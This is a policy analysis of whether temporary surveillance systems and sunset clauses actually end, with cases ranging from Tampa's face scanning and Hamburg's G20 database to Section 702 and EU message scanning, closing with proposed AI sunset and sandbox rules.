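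Tampa's system produced no correct matches, which made it unusually hard to defend. South Wales Police could at least point to some correct matches at the 2017 Champions League final. Tampa's software was also free, so nobody had to justify a large purchase, and the annual agreement gave the police a regular occasion to stop. Even so, the Tampa police had wanted to continue in 2002 on much the same evidence.

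The 36 cameras in Ybor City stayed. Krause reports that the city had installed them a few years before the software, so they had a use without it. Face matching also returned to Tampa. According to IAPP, by 2010 officers were photographing people they had stopped for traffic violations and comparing the pictures with 7.5 million mugshots, which had led to more than 500 arrests. Matching a close-up of someone standing still is much easier than matching a face moving through a crowd, which Tampa had tried without success.

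### Vancouver in 2010: a promise on the record

The privacy commissioners of Canada and British Columbia began pressing for the removal of Vancouver's Olympic cameras well before the Games, knowing that Athens had kept the cameras from its own. In February 2009, David Loukidelis, the provincial commissioner, was worried that cameras downtown or around the venues could stay indefinitely (The Tyee, 2009). The two offices were in contact with the police-led Olympic security unit for more than a year, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy and the 2010 Olympics*. When the network went live, Canada's assistant privacy commissioner said the authorities had promised to take the cameras down, CTV News' *1,000 security cameras watching Vancouver, Whistler* reports.

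The city also gave the provincial commissioner a privacy impact assessment, which describes what data a system will collect and how it could harm people. Saunders adds that the project manager sent updates during 18 months of planning. City councillor Andrea Reimer told The Georgia Straight that staff would stop watching the street cameras at midnight on 29 March 2010, about a week after the Paralympics, even if some cameras took longer to remove.

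It is unclear how much the commissioners achieved. The leased venue cameras would probably have been removed anyway. The city's own street cameras are a better test of the commissioners' influence, since no contract required the city to return them. The city took most of these down but kept some for later events.

The city's director of emergency management had said the street cameras were temporary and would be used only during the Olympics. The city also described them as a "redeployable unit" worth $435,000, according to Galasso, a sociology student who wrote about the cameras at the time. The two descriptions are compatible if "temporary" meant only that a camera would leave a particular street corner.

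In The Georgia Straight's *Civil liberties watchdog criticizes Vancouver's Olympic security camera plan*, Micheal Vonn of the B.C. Civil Liberties Association objected that a permanent control centre for "temporary cameras" made no sense, and predicted that the cameras would therefore stay. The prediction was mostly wrong, but the city did keep a monitoring station, which the promise to take down the cameras did not cover.

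### Hamburg: deleting the faces after the G20

Riots broke out in Hamburg during the G20 summit of world leaders in July 2017. From that November, a police unit investigating the riots used software called Videmo 360 to find the faces in its footage and turn them into templates. Investigators could then search for a suspect in all the footage at once. *Face recognition after G20* (2019) reports more than 15,000 videos and 16,000 images. By its figures, nearly three quarters of the data came from an online portal where the public could upload recordings.

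Most of the people in the footage were probably not suspects. The court judgment on the database, VG Hamburg's *17 K 203/19*, notes that the summit drew critics from all over Europe to large marches. Linksfraktion Hamburg's *Datenschutz-Urteil* (2019), a statement by the Left party in the city's parliament, points out that the software processed the faces of everyone in the footage, whether or not the police were investigating them.

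The database does not seem to have been very useful. By August 2018 the software had helped identify only three people, according to *G20 in Hamburg* (2018), though the city planned to keep it for future big events.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, ordered the police to delete the templates on 18 December 2018. The order, HmbBfDI's *Einsatz der Gesichtserkennungssoftware „Videmo 360“ durch die Polizei Hamburg* (2018), did not require them to delete the footage. Caspar pointed out that officers had searched for suspects without automatic face recognition before the summit and could still do so. He held that only the legislature could decide whether the police may use such a tool, according to Virtuelles Datenschutzbüro's *Mündliche Verhandlung zum Einsatz von Gesichtserkennungssoftware*.

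The police challenged the deletion order in court instead of complying, and by September 2019 they had run another 92 searches, for a total of 782. In October the city's administrative court ruled against the order.

The Hamburg police deleted the database even though they had won. They told the commissioner that they no longer needed it for the G20 prosecutions, according to Identity Week's *Hamburg deletes facial database for G20*. The commissioner's office announced the deletion in May 2020 (*Polizei Hamburg*, 2020), about two and a half years after the police began building the database. The office had serious concerns about how the police logged access to it. Without good logs, nobody can check afterwards whether officers searched only for G20 suspects.

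The police probably deleted the database because the investigation it served was ending. The commissioner's attention may have made them less inclined to look for a new purpose, but there is no direct evidence of that. If the police had obeyed the order at once, they would have deleted the templates 17 months earlier. The deletion did not stop them from building a similar database after another summit, since they could still use the software.

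### JR East: one group off the watchlist

JR East, a large Japanese railway company, added facial recognition to some of its station cameras in July 2021, shortly before Tokyo hosted the delayed Olympics. The watchlist had three groups: people who had been in prison for serious crimes against the company or its passengers, named criminal suspects, and people behaving suspiciously. On 21 September, just over two weeks after the Paralympics ended, the company removed the former prisoners from the list, citing a "lack of societal consent", according to SoraNews24's *Japanese train operator scraps plan to identify past offenders* (2021).

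It is unclear whether the company had put any released prisoners on the list. SoraNews24 reports that it "unregistered" them, while the headline above *JR East stations suspend to use facial recognition to track ex-convicts* (Ogawa and Akada, 2021) refers to a "plan". If the list was still empty, JR East gave up very little.

Ozaki (2022), in *The Use of Live Facial Recognition Technology by Private Entities*, attributes the criticism to JR East's failure to fully disclose its rules for using the system. The company could easily stop searching for the most controversial group without changing any cameras, and continue searching for the other two. On 12 October campaigners went to its head office to demand that it take down all the facial recognition cameras. According to the campaigners' own account, *JR East refuses to respond to any protests from users*, the company refused to answer their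 questions, citing security.

The dispute did not turn the Japanese public against facial recognition in general. In August 2026, Jiji Press' *Facial Recognition Technology Coming into Wider Use in Japan* described the technology's growing use for shop payments and ticketless entry through station gates. Customers who sign up for a payment service have at least chosen to use it, unlike passengers who walk past a security camera.

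### The 2026 World Cup: Vancouver

Sixteen cities in Canada, Mexico and the United States hosted the men's football World Cup in June and July 2026. Vancouver and Seattle made promises about their cameras that were specific enough to check. We can't judge the whole tournament from two cities, but they show how differently officials can use the word "temporary".

The City of Vancouver's *FWC26 Situational Awareness Common Program Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes 190 cameras in six zones, including the fan festival, two training grounds and the streets leading to the stadium. Much as in the French trial, software analysed the pictures to estimate crowd density and alert operators to events such as a car in a closed area. The city ruled out facial recognition. The cameras were to operate from 7 June to 19 July, after which the city would switch them off and remove the whole network.

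This promise is stronger than the one from 2010 because it covers the equipment and the data as well as the permission to operate. The city and the police normally keep video for 30 days, so the system should have deleted the last routine recordings by about 18 August, though they can keep footage for investigations longer. Removal was also a condition of the programme's approval, and the assessment does not cover any later use of the cameras, so the city would have to make a new case to keep them.

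The final system was also narrower than the one the city first planned. Mackin reports in *Vancouver’s World Cup organizers have big plans for surveillance camera network* that the city's call for bids included connections to as many as 1,000 existing cameras. In the assessment, the city states that existing networks do not feed into the new one. The City of Vancouver (2026) refused a request for the document in February and published it only later, so outsiders could not examine these plans early.

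There seems to be no public confirmation that the 190 cameras have been removed. The Vancouver Police Department's *FIFA policing wraps up after world class tournament in Vancouver* (2026) announced the end of World Cup policing on 20 July, but that doesn't prove that the camera network has been dismantled. The city's promise also covers only that network. Police pilots flew drones more than 800 times during the tournament, according to CP24's *Vancouver police tell of drones, drunks and record deployment* (2026), and the force presumably still has the drones and the trained pilots.

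Vancouver has good reason to keep its promise. In January 2026 the provincial privacy commissioner's office ordered the neighbouring city of Richmond to remove a camera system from an intersection and erase all its footage, as RED FM's *B.C. Privacy watchdog orders city to remove surveillance cameras and erase data* (2026) reports. But the Vancouver Police Department would probably want the used cameras. It has had its own in the Downtown Eastside, a poor district with a lot of violent crime, for about a year and calls them an important investigative tool.

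### The 2026 World Cup: Seattle

Seattle promised only to switch off its stadium cameras. They belonged to a police programme that the city started in April 2025 with 62 cameras in three areas and decided to extend to three more later that year, according to Seattle City Council's *Councilmember Saka calls on Mayor Wilson to turn on CCTV* (2026). One of the new areas was the Stadium District, where FOX 13 Seattle's *100 days in* mentions at least 20 cameras.

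Seattle's new mayor, Katie Wilson, had campaigned against surveillance. In March 2026 her office announced that it was pausing the expansion until an outside audit of privacy and data rules was complete (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2026). Workers would still install the stadium cameras, but Wilson would turn them on only if there was a credible threat. Council members pressed for more. Kroman reports in *Seattle to use security cameras near stadiums during FIFA World Cup matches* that shortly before the tournament, after briefings from the police and the FBI, Wilson decided there was such a threat.

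Seattle switched off its Stadium District CCTV cameras on 7 July, after the city's last match. This kept the mayor's commitment, as the Seattle Mayor's Office's *Update on Stadium District CCTV Cameras* says. The cameras stayed on their poles without power, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle divided over permanent use of CCTV cameras around city* (2026). Activists wanted them removed at once. The head of the Downtown Seattle Association said that switching them off "makes zero sense" because residents were still there after the visitors left.

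That argument could justify keeping almost any event system, since every host city has residents. The head of the local organising committee cited the small number of incidents as evidence that the cameras had made people safer. But the matches were also heavily policed, and most matches are peaceful anyway.

On 10 November Wilson announced that the city would turn the stadium cameras back on and go ahead with the expansion into two more neighbourhoods. KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026) reports that the city will spend the next several months on the audit's recommendations, including rules on how long the police can keep video and who can see it. The city is therefore adding cameras before it has finished the safeguards that the pause was meant to allow time for. Wilson defends this by saying that the audit found no gaps big enough to make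 misuse likely in the meantime.

The Policing Project at New York University, which carried out the audit, assessed the risks to civil liberties. The mayor had given data security as a reason for the pause, but Sundberg (2026) notes in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* that the audit did not examine cybersecurity. The auditors recommended requiring investigators to get a warrant to search the footage, according to Barnett in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*. They also found only "thin" evidence that watching everyone in a public place helps the police solve or prevent crime, PubliCola reports.

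The interim police chief gave the cameras much of the credit for Seattle having no homicides in June, but one month is very little evidence. A city that averages two homicides a month would have none in about one month in seven by chance alone. The chief's other claim, that the programme has helped solve 17 homicides, is more relevant, but it doesn't show how many of those cases detectives would have solved without the programme.

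Seattle's stadium cameras lapsed for four months. The city had switched them on because of a threat to the World Cup and will now use them for everyday policing, so they count as expanded. Wilson did not break the promise about the World Cup, but it offered little protection because the cameras were already in place and the council had approved them for a police pilot that did not end with the tournament.

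### The cities that cancelled Flock

Many American cities have got rid of their number-plate readers. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, rents readers to police forces and stores their records in a searchable network. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities dropping Flock surveillance cameras*. The count does not include places that signed up or renewed over the same period.

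Unlike Tampa's face scanner, the licence plate readers were popular with the police for solving crimes. Residents objected mainly because others might also use the records. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) links the cancellations to President Trump's immigration crackdown. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) attributes the decision in Mountain View, California, to unauthorised access. A tracker kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, lists similar reasons elsewhere, such as fears about data security in Avon, Colorado, where the council voted four to three to cancel.

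These cases qualify the earlier argument that a loss of privacy is spread too thinly for anyone to fight over it. Someone who fears that a plate record could lead to a relative's deportation has a lot to lose, and will go to a council meeting. Elected councils also made many of the decisions, and a councillor may fear angry voters more than blame for an unsolved crime.

Some of the systems taken down were trials. Sumpter Township, Michigan, began a free trial in April 2026 and ended it in August after hearing from residents, according to Michigan Public's *Communities across Michigan move to ditch Flock cameras* (2026). Mountain View, which had a pilot, turned its cameras off on 2 February, and its council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026).

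A city can easily give up rented cameras, but it may have to wait for the supplier to collect them. The council of Flagstaff, Arizona, ended its contract with Flock in December 2025, and the cameras were turned off immediately. Flock needed a roadside work permit to take them down, and it had that permit only by 28 January, according to Flagscanner's *City of Flagstaff provides update on removal of Flock safety cameras*. The cameras therefore stood unused for at least four weeks. In Hood County, Texas, officials did not want to rely on the supplier to turn off three license plate readers, so they had a constable unplug and cover them, according to Breached.Company (2026), a security blog.

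The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted in October 2025 to pause the use of 16 Flock cameras that had gone up the month before. During the pause, Flock installed two more without the city's knowledge, and the city ended the contract over what it called a "material breach of our trust", according to *Cambridge ends contract for license plate cameras after ‘breach of trust’* (2025). A council that pauses a system needs to know what the supplier is still doing, and should probably send someone to check.

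Mountain View and Cambridge paused their readers and later cancelled them. Everett and Stanwood, in Washington state, switched theirs back on after a new state law exempted the records from public disclosure requests, according to The Daily Herald. The law protects privacy by preventing stalkers from requesting the records, but it also makes it harder for journalists to check how the police use them.

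A cancellation can also be just a change of supplier. The same blog reports that Denver dropped Flock and gave a plate-reader contract to a rival, Axon, in March 2026. The city will still read drivers' plates, so a count of lost Flock contracts overstates how much surveillance has ended.

### Ownership and removal

Officials found it easiest to remove things that someone else owned or that existed only as data. Tampa's police could let a no-charge software agreement expire, and Vancouver's security unit could return its leased cameras. Deleting a face database or part of a watchlist costs almost nothing. Most of the equipment that stayed belonged to the authorities or to a programme they meant to continue, which fits the earlier argument about money already spent.

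Public opposition may also explain the removals. In Tampa and at JR East, the part that was removed was also the part people disliked most, and ordinary cameras rarely cause as much anger as facial recognition. Renting makes a system cheaper to stop using, but a city still has to want to stop. Dunwoody, Georgia, kept using Flock while other cities cancelled.

| System | Main cause of removal or shutdown | Time until then | What remained |
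|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa face scanning | No correct matches | About 26 months | 36 cameras; face matching later returned at traffic stops |
| Vancouver 2010, venue cameras | Lease ended | Within months of the Games | None of the 900 cameras |
| Vancouver 2010, street cameras | Council's promise, with pressure from privacy commissioners | Monitoring due to end about a week after the Paralympics | 14 cameras for reuse, two on buildings, a monitoring station |
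| Hamburg face database | Police no longer needed it | About 30 months | Software |
| JR East, released offenders | Public criticism | About two months | Cameras and the other two watchlist groups |
| Vancouver 2026 | Planned end date | Due after six weeks; removal unconfirmed | Unknown for the cameras; probably police drones |
| Seattle stadium cameras | Mayor's promise | Off after about a month | All the cameras, which the city decided four months later to switch back on |
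| Sumpter Township plate readers | Residents' objections | About four months | Unknown |
| Flagstaff plate readers | Council ended the contract | Off at once | Switched-off cameras for at least four weeks |
| Cambridge plate readers | Supplier added cameras during a pause | About three months | None of the original 16 cameras |

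## How sunset clauses on surveillance powers have worked

Cities found it easiest to give up equipment they had rented, because they only had to let an agreement run out. A sunset clause applies the same idea to a law. An ordinary statute stays in force until its opponents find a majority to repeal it, but one with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters find a majority again by a fixed date. The date also forces a debate that legislators might otherwise put off. By then they should know more than anyone could in the weeks after an attack, such as how often officials used the power and whether it worked.

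### Arguments for and against an expiry date

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) treats statutes that expire as a way of deciding in stages. Legislators who face a new risk know little about it, so they act provisionally and correct their mistakes later. The expiry date also gives them some leverage over the executive, because an agency that needs a renewal has a reason to answer their questions. But renewing a law takes time and gives lobbyists another chance to influence it.

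In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás defends sunset clauses and experimental laws (the legal form of a pilot), as long as the experiments have a clear aim and a proper evaluation. In *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, De Vries and Molloy similarly think that sunset clauses can restore democratic accountability only if legislators review the evidence well.

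Other scholars doubt that the benefits appear in practice. In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that temporary statutes do not restrain public spending as their defenders hope, and that they harm the political process. A temporary law can also prepare people for a permanent one. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) propose temporary law as a "nudge" that lets people try an arrangement they would not have chosen. This is attractive if people can judge the result for themselves, as they can with a smoking ban in bars, but they can't easily judge surveillance that is secret.

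A sunset clause may also help a bad law pass. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) mentions the criticism that these clauses are the "spoonful of sugar" that gets such a law through parliament. Wavering legislators can vote for a power they dislike and tell themselves it will end.

Whether this matters depends on how often legislatures renew. Suppose, with invented figures, that a permanent surveillance law has a 40% chance of passing and that a four-year sunset clause would raise the chance to 80%. Over 20 years, the permanent version would be in force for eight years on average, if nobody repealed it. The temporary version would average about 13 years if legislators renewed it nine times out of ten, and about six if they renewed it half the time. On these figures, a sunset clause leads to more years of surveillance on average whenever the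 chance of renewal is above roughly 64%.

Australia's experience gives the critics some support. McGarrity and colleagues found sunset clauses in only two federal anti-terrorism laws. One, from 2003, let the domestic intelligence agency compel people to answer questions and detain them for questioning, even if they were not suspects. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that the next expiry date and the official review before it would have little effect, because politics would almost certainly decide the outcome. That prediction was too pessimistic about detention. The official reviewer recommended abolishing the detention power, which the agency had never used, and parliament did so in 2020. But parliament kept compulsory questioning and extended it to espionage and foreign interference.

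### The PATRIOT Act

The United States Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

Congress kept an end date for the other two powers. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court order. Congress added some safeguards to section 215, including a way for companies to challenge an order. A third power, from a 2004 law, had the same end date. It covered "lone wolf" suspects, foreigners whom investigators suspected of terrorism but could not link to any group.

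Congress extended these three powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing them. Most of the public did not know that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it in 2013. The renewal debates had therefore taken place without the most important fact about the law. A sunset clause can force legislators to debate a secret programme without ensuring that the debate is informed.

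In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The three powers lapsed on 1 June, and a day later the USA FREEDOM Act restored them until December 2019. The new law ended the bulk collection and left the call records with the phone companies, where the NSA could query them with a court order. The NSA later stopped using this system. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, then found that it had cost about $100 million by 2019 and had led to only one significant investigation.

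After one more short extension, the three powers lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, but the Senate did not pass its own version until May, and President Trump then threatened a veto. He was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, which had relied on permanent law rather than the three powers. The FBI could still use the expired powers in investigations it had begun before the lapse.

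### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies don't need a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant.

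Congress enacted section 702 in 2008 and has renewed it for several years at a time on three occasions:

- In December 2012 it extended the power for five years without changes.
- In January 2018 it extended it to the end of 2023. In some criminal investigations, the FBI now needed a court order to read what it found about an American.
- In April 2024 it extended it for two years. It wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searches into law and tightened them, but also widened the range of companies that must help with collection.

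The 2018 requirement to obtain an order had almost no practical effect. By 2023 the FBI had never obtained one, even in cases where the law required it. The 2024 changes came after declassified court opinions described improper searches for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Congress also passed short extensions in December 2017 and December 2023, and it did so again in 2026. In April, votes on a five-year and an 18-month renewal both failed, and Congress moved the end date from 20 to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that added criminal penalties for abuses and required the FBI to explain in writing its searches for Americans (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate did not accept it, and the two chambers agreed on another extension,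 to 12 June.

Section 702 expired that day, in what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called likely the first meaningful lapse in the law's history. The immediate cause was a dispute over Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for the renewal collapsed over the appointment, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

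The collection has continued anyway. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued under the old law remain in force until they expire and that companies must still obey them. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University that wants a warrant requirement, the court approved the latest procedures on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. When an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with an order issued under it, and the court ruled against the company.

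The government had therefore secured a year of collection about five weeks before the April deadline. Some protection of this kind is sensible because an abrupt stop could interrupt urgent investigations, but a transition of a few weeks would be enough. With nine months of collection left, legislators can let the law expire without facing the consequences, so the deadline puts much less pressure on them to decide.

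The pressure should return in 2027, when the orders expire. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target and have to show that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent, which it could hardly do for 350,000 people. Before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order.

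By early December 2026 Congress had not restored Section 702. Some supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). He was probably right, because opponents of warrantless searches had gained seats in the midterm elections. More than 25 civil society groups objected to using the defence bill this way. Congress has to pass that bill every year, so members who oppose the surveillance would find it hard to vote against it. Attaching the renewal would largely cancel the advantage that a sunset clause gives opponents.

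### French algorithms and emergency powers

France's intelligence law of July 2015 allowed intelligence services to use software to search data about phone and internet connections for patterns that might indicate a terrorist threat. The software used data such as who contacted whom and when, without names, and the services needed further permission to identify anyone. Parliament authorised this as an experiment until the end of 2018.

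The services started their first algorithm only in October 2017, more than two years into the experiment. That same month, with almost no results to judge, Parliament extended the experiment to the end of 2020. A second extension took it to the end of 2021. In July 2021, with three algorithms in use, Parliament made the power permanent and let the software analyse full web addresses as well. In 2024 it added a new experiment to detect foreign interference. The results of the first experiment are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they justified the new one.

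The state of emergency that France declared after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 led to permanent law in a different way. It let prefects order house searches and the interior minister confine people to their homes, both without a judge's prior approval. Parliament extended it six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017.

Two days earlier, a new counter-terrorism law had moved four emergency powers into ordinary law in a narrower form. The authorities could set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes. Searches now needed a judge's approval, and restrictions had to leave a suspect free to move within at least their own municipality. The four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent in the same law as the algorithms.

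The emergency therefore ended, and the police lost their broadest powers, but legislators had to accept permanent measures they might have refused in 2015. Critics of the 2017 law said it made the emergency normal, while the government argued that it allowed the emergency to end. Both descriptions are accurate. Someone whose home the police want to search has more protection than during the emergency, because a judge must now approve the search, but less than before it.

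### The EU's permission to scan messages

Large technology companies have for years scanned private messages for images of child sexual abuse, often by comparing a digital fingerprint of each image with a database of known material. In December 2020 a change in EU law brought messaging services under strict confidentiality rules, which made the scanning unlawful. The EU responded in July 2021 with a temporary exemption that let companies continue voluntarily. It was meant to last three years, while legislators worked out permanent rules.

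The permanent rules were not ready in time, so in 2024 the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, largely unchanged. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it by two more years. The European Parliament wanted to extend it only to August 2027 and to allow searches for new images or for attempts to groom children only after a specific report. Talks with the member states failed on 16 March 2026, according to Agence Europe (2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption expired (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026).

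heise online's *Chat control* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced they would "continue to take voluntary measures" after the exemption expired, although the Commission said they no longer had a legal basis. Their motive was understandable, because missing an abused child is much worse than an unnecessary scan, and almost 250 child rights organisations shared their concern. But the expiry did not by itself protect anyone's messages. Regulators would have had to enforce the confidentiality rules against companies looking for child abuse, and few regulators would want to do that.

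In July the member states sent the proposal back to Parliament for a second reading, where rejecting or amending the text took an absolute majority of all members, 360 votes. Without that majority, the text would pass. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) gives the result as 314 votes for rejection and 276 against, which was too few to stop the exemption's return. In March, under different voting rules, 311 votes had been enough to end it.

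*The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, adds that 112 members did not vote, which in effect helped the proposal. A ban on searching for grooming received 346 votes, 14 short of the threshold. Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The new exemption has applied since 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028.

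This exclusion changes little about present scanning, because companies can't read encrypted messages in transit anyway. It mainly prevents them from relying on the exemption to scan messages on users' phones before encryption. Negotiators have provisionally agreed to keep encrypted messages out of the permanent rules too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). They were still disputing which people and what content companies may scan, and the next talks were due on 8 December.

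### The Coronavirus Act

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020 and set most of its provisions to expire after two years. Only a few concerned surveillance. Police could keep some fingerprints and DNA profiles for longer on national security grounds if the pandemic prevented them from reviewing the records, and urgent surveillance warrants could last longer before a judge had to approve them. Other provisions included rules on court hearings by video and the detention of people who might be infectious.

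The House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to continue the temporary provisions. It approved them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal count in October 2021. MPs could only keep or reject the whole set, so an MP who objected to the detention power would also have had to vote against the measures that kept the courts running. There was good reason to consider that power separately, because prosecutors who reviewed the charges brought under it during the first year found that they were all wrong.

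By February 2022 ministers had ended about half of the roughly 40 temporary provisions they had the power to end. Most of the rest expired in March. A few lasted up to six months longer, and Parliament later put some useful ones, including video hearings, into permanent law.

The Coronavirus Act is the clearest example here of a sunset clause that worked as promised. But it was an easy case, because the pandemic emergency was ending and ministers had little use left for the powers. The government also kept its most intrusive pandemic power, since the lockdowns had relied mainly on a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date.

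### What separates the outcomes

| Power | Renewed unchanged | Renewed with new safeguards | Made permanent | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act, 14 provisions | Two short extensions | – | 2006 | – |
| Roving wiretaps, business records and "lone wolf" power | 2009, 2010, 2011 (twice), 2019 | 2006, 2015 | – | 2020 |
| Section 702 | 2012, 2017, 2023, 2026 (twice) | 2018, 2024 | – | June 2026, though collection continues |
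| French intelligence algorithms | 2017, 2020 | – | 2021, with wider scope | – |
| French emergency powers | Four powers, 2020 | Four powers moved to ordinary law, 2017 | Four powers, 2021 | The rest, 2017 |
| EU scanning exemption | 2024 | July 2026 | – | April to July 2026 |
| Coronavirus Act | – | – | A few provisions | Most provisions, by 2022 |

A renewal rate calculated from this table would mean very little, because the cases are not a random sample and the result depends on whether laws or provisions are counted. As with event security, the cases that end quietly attract few researchers. Legislators also tend to attach sunset clauses to the powers that worry them most, so ordinary temporary laws may turn out differently. The PATRIOT Act and the Coronavirus Act are one case each when counted as laws, but 14 provisions of the first became permanent and more than 30 provisions of the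 second expired.

Most of the Coronavirus Act expired because the government no longer wanted it. Powers that a government wanted to keep lapsed only when their supporters disagreed among themselves or lost votes over something else, such as the Pulte appointment in 2026. Trump's veto threat in 2020 came after the powers had lapsed, but it helped stop Congress from restoring them. The EU exemption comes closest to an exception, because the European Parliament objected to the scanning itself. None of the lapses seems to have followed an official evaluation that found the power useless, although the watchdog's report on phone records may have made the 2020 lapse easier to accept.

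New safeguards usually followed information that the government had not volunteered. Snowden's leak and a court ruling preceded the 2015 reform, and declassified court opinions preceded the one in 2024. No similar disclosures preceded the French Parliament's decision to make the algorithms permanent, and there was no comparable public argument about how the intelligence services had used them. Two cases can't show that disclosure made the difference, since France had also suffered worse terrorist attacks than the United States in those years. But a review that depends on an agency's own account is unlikely to uncover the agency's mistakes.

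### Does renewal with better safeguards count as success?

Most of these sunset clauses did not end the surveillance powers they covered. That would be a strange test of their success, though, because a useful power ought to survive a review. Under Gersen's idea of deciding in stages, a renewal would count as a success if legislators had learned something and improved the law.

The USA FREEDOM Act is the best example. In November 2014 a similar reform got 58 votes to 42 in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed to proceed. The Snowden documents had been public for more than a year, but the powers had another six months to run. In June 2015, a day after the powers lapsed, the Senate passed the reform by 67 votes to 32. Supporters of surveillance could no longer keep the old law by blocking a new one. The court ruling that May also helped, but without the deadline, a Senate that had refused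 to act for two years probably wouldn't have passed the reform that week.

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 is harder to judge. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from close to 3 million in 2021, before it changed its search system, to 119,383 in 2022 and, according to official statistics, about 57,000 in 2023. They fell by another 90% in 2024, when the new law took effect, to 5,518, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The decline therefore began before Congress acted. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to improve, which would be a benefit of the sunset clause that doesn't appear in any statute, or the FBI may have acted because the court kept criticising it. In either case, the new law probably made the improvement harder to reverse.

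A safeguard should count only if it changes what an agency does. The court order that Congress required in 2018 does not count, because the FBI never obtained one. A renewal bill can also expand surveillance powers, as in 2024, when Congress widened the range of companies that must help with collection. A fair assessment of a renewal has to include both the safeguards and the expansions. It also needs figures on how much the powers were used before and after, which American agencies publish and French agencies mostly do not.

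## Sunset clauses and pilots proposed for AI

The laws that legislators in Washington and Paris kept renewing put an end date on a surveillance power. Many proposals for AI put the date on something else, such as an exemption from a rule or a doctor's duty to check each decision. The old rule returns when an exemption expires, but if a human check expires, the AI system keeps running with less supervision.

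### Permission to use a system

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop and delete the data and the results.

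The ban has no end date, and only the approval for a particular use expires. Under a review clause, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices, but the ban stays if the Commission does nothing. The Act is much stricter than the British system, in which senior police officers approve their own force's deployments. But it leaves the maximum length of an approval to national law, so a country could copy the French rules for "permanently exposed" places and approve a use for years.

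### A waiver of rules

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a product under supervision for a limited time, and the authorities sometimes waive some rules. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal sandbox in the SANDBOX Act of September 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025) quotes draft wording that would let companies offer AI products to consumers without meeting the "enforcement, licensing, or authorization requirements" of the waived rules. A waiver would last two years and be renewable for up to ten years in total, according to the law firm Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*.

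Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* reports objections from Public Citizen, a consumer group. An application would succeed automatically if the agency responsible for the rule did not act within 90 days. The director of the White House science office, which would run the scheme, could also overrule an agency that refused. Cruz replied that a sandbox "is not a free pass".

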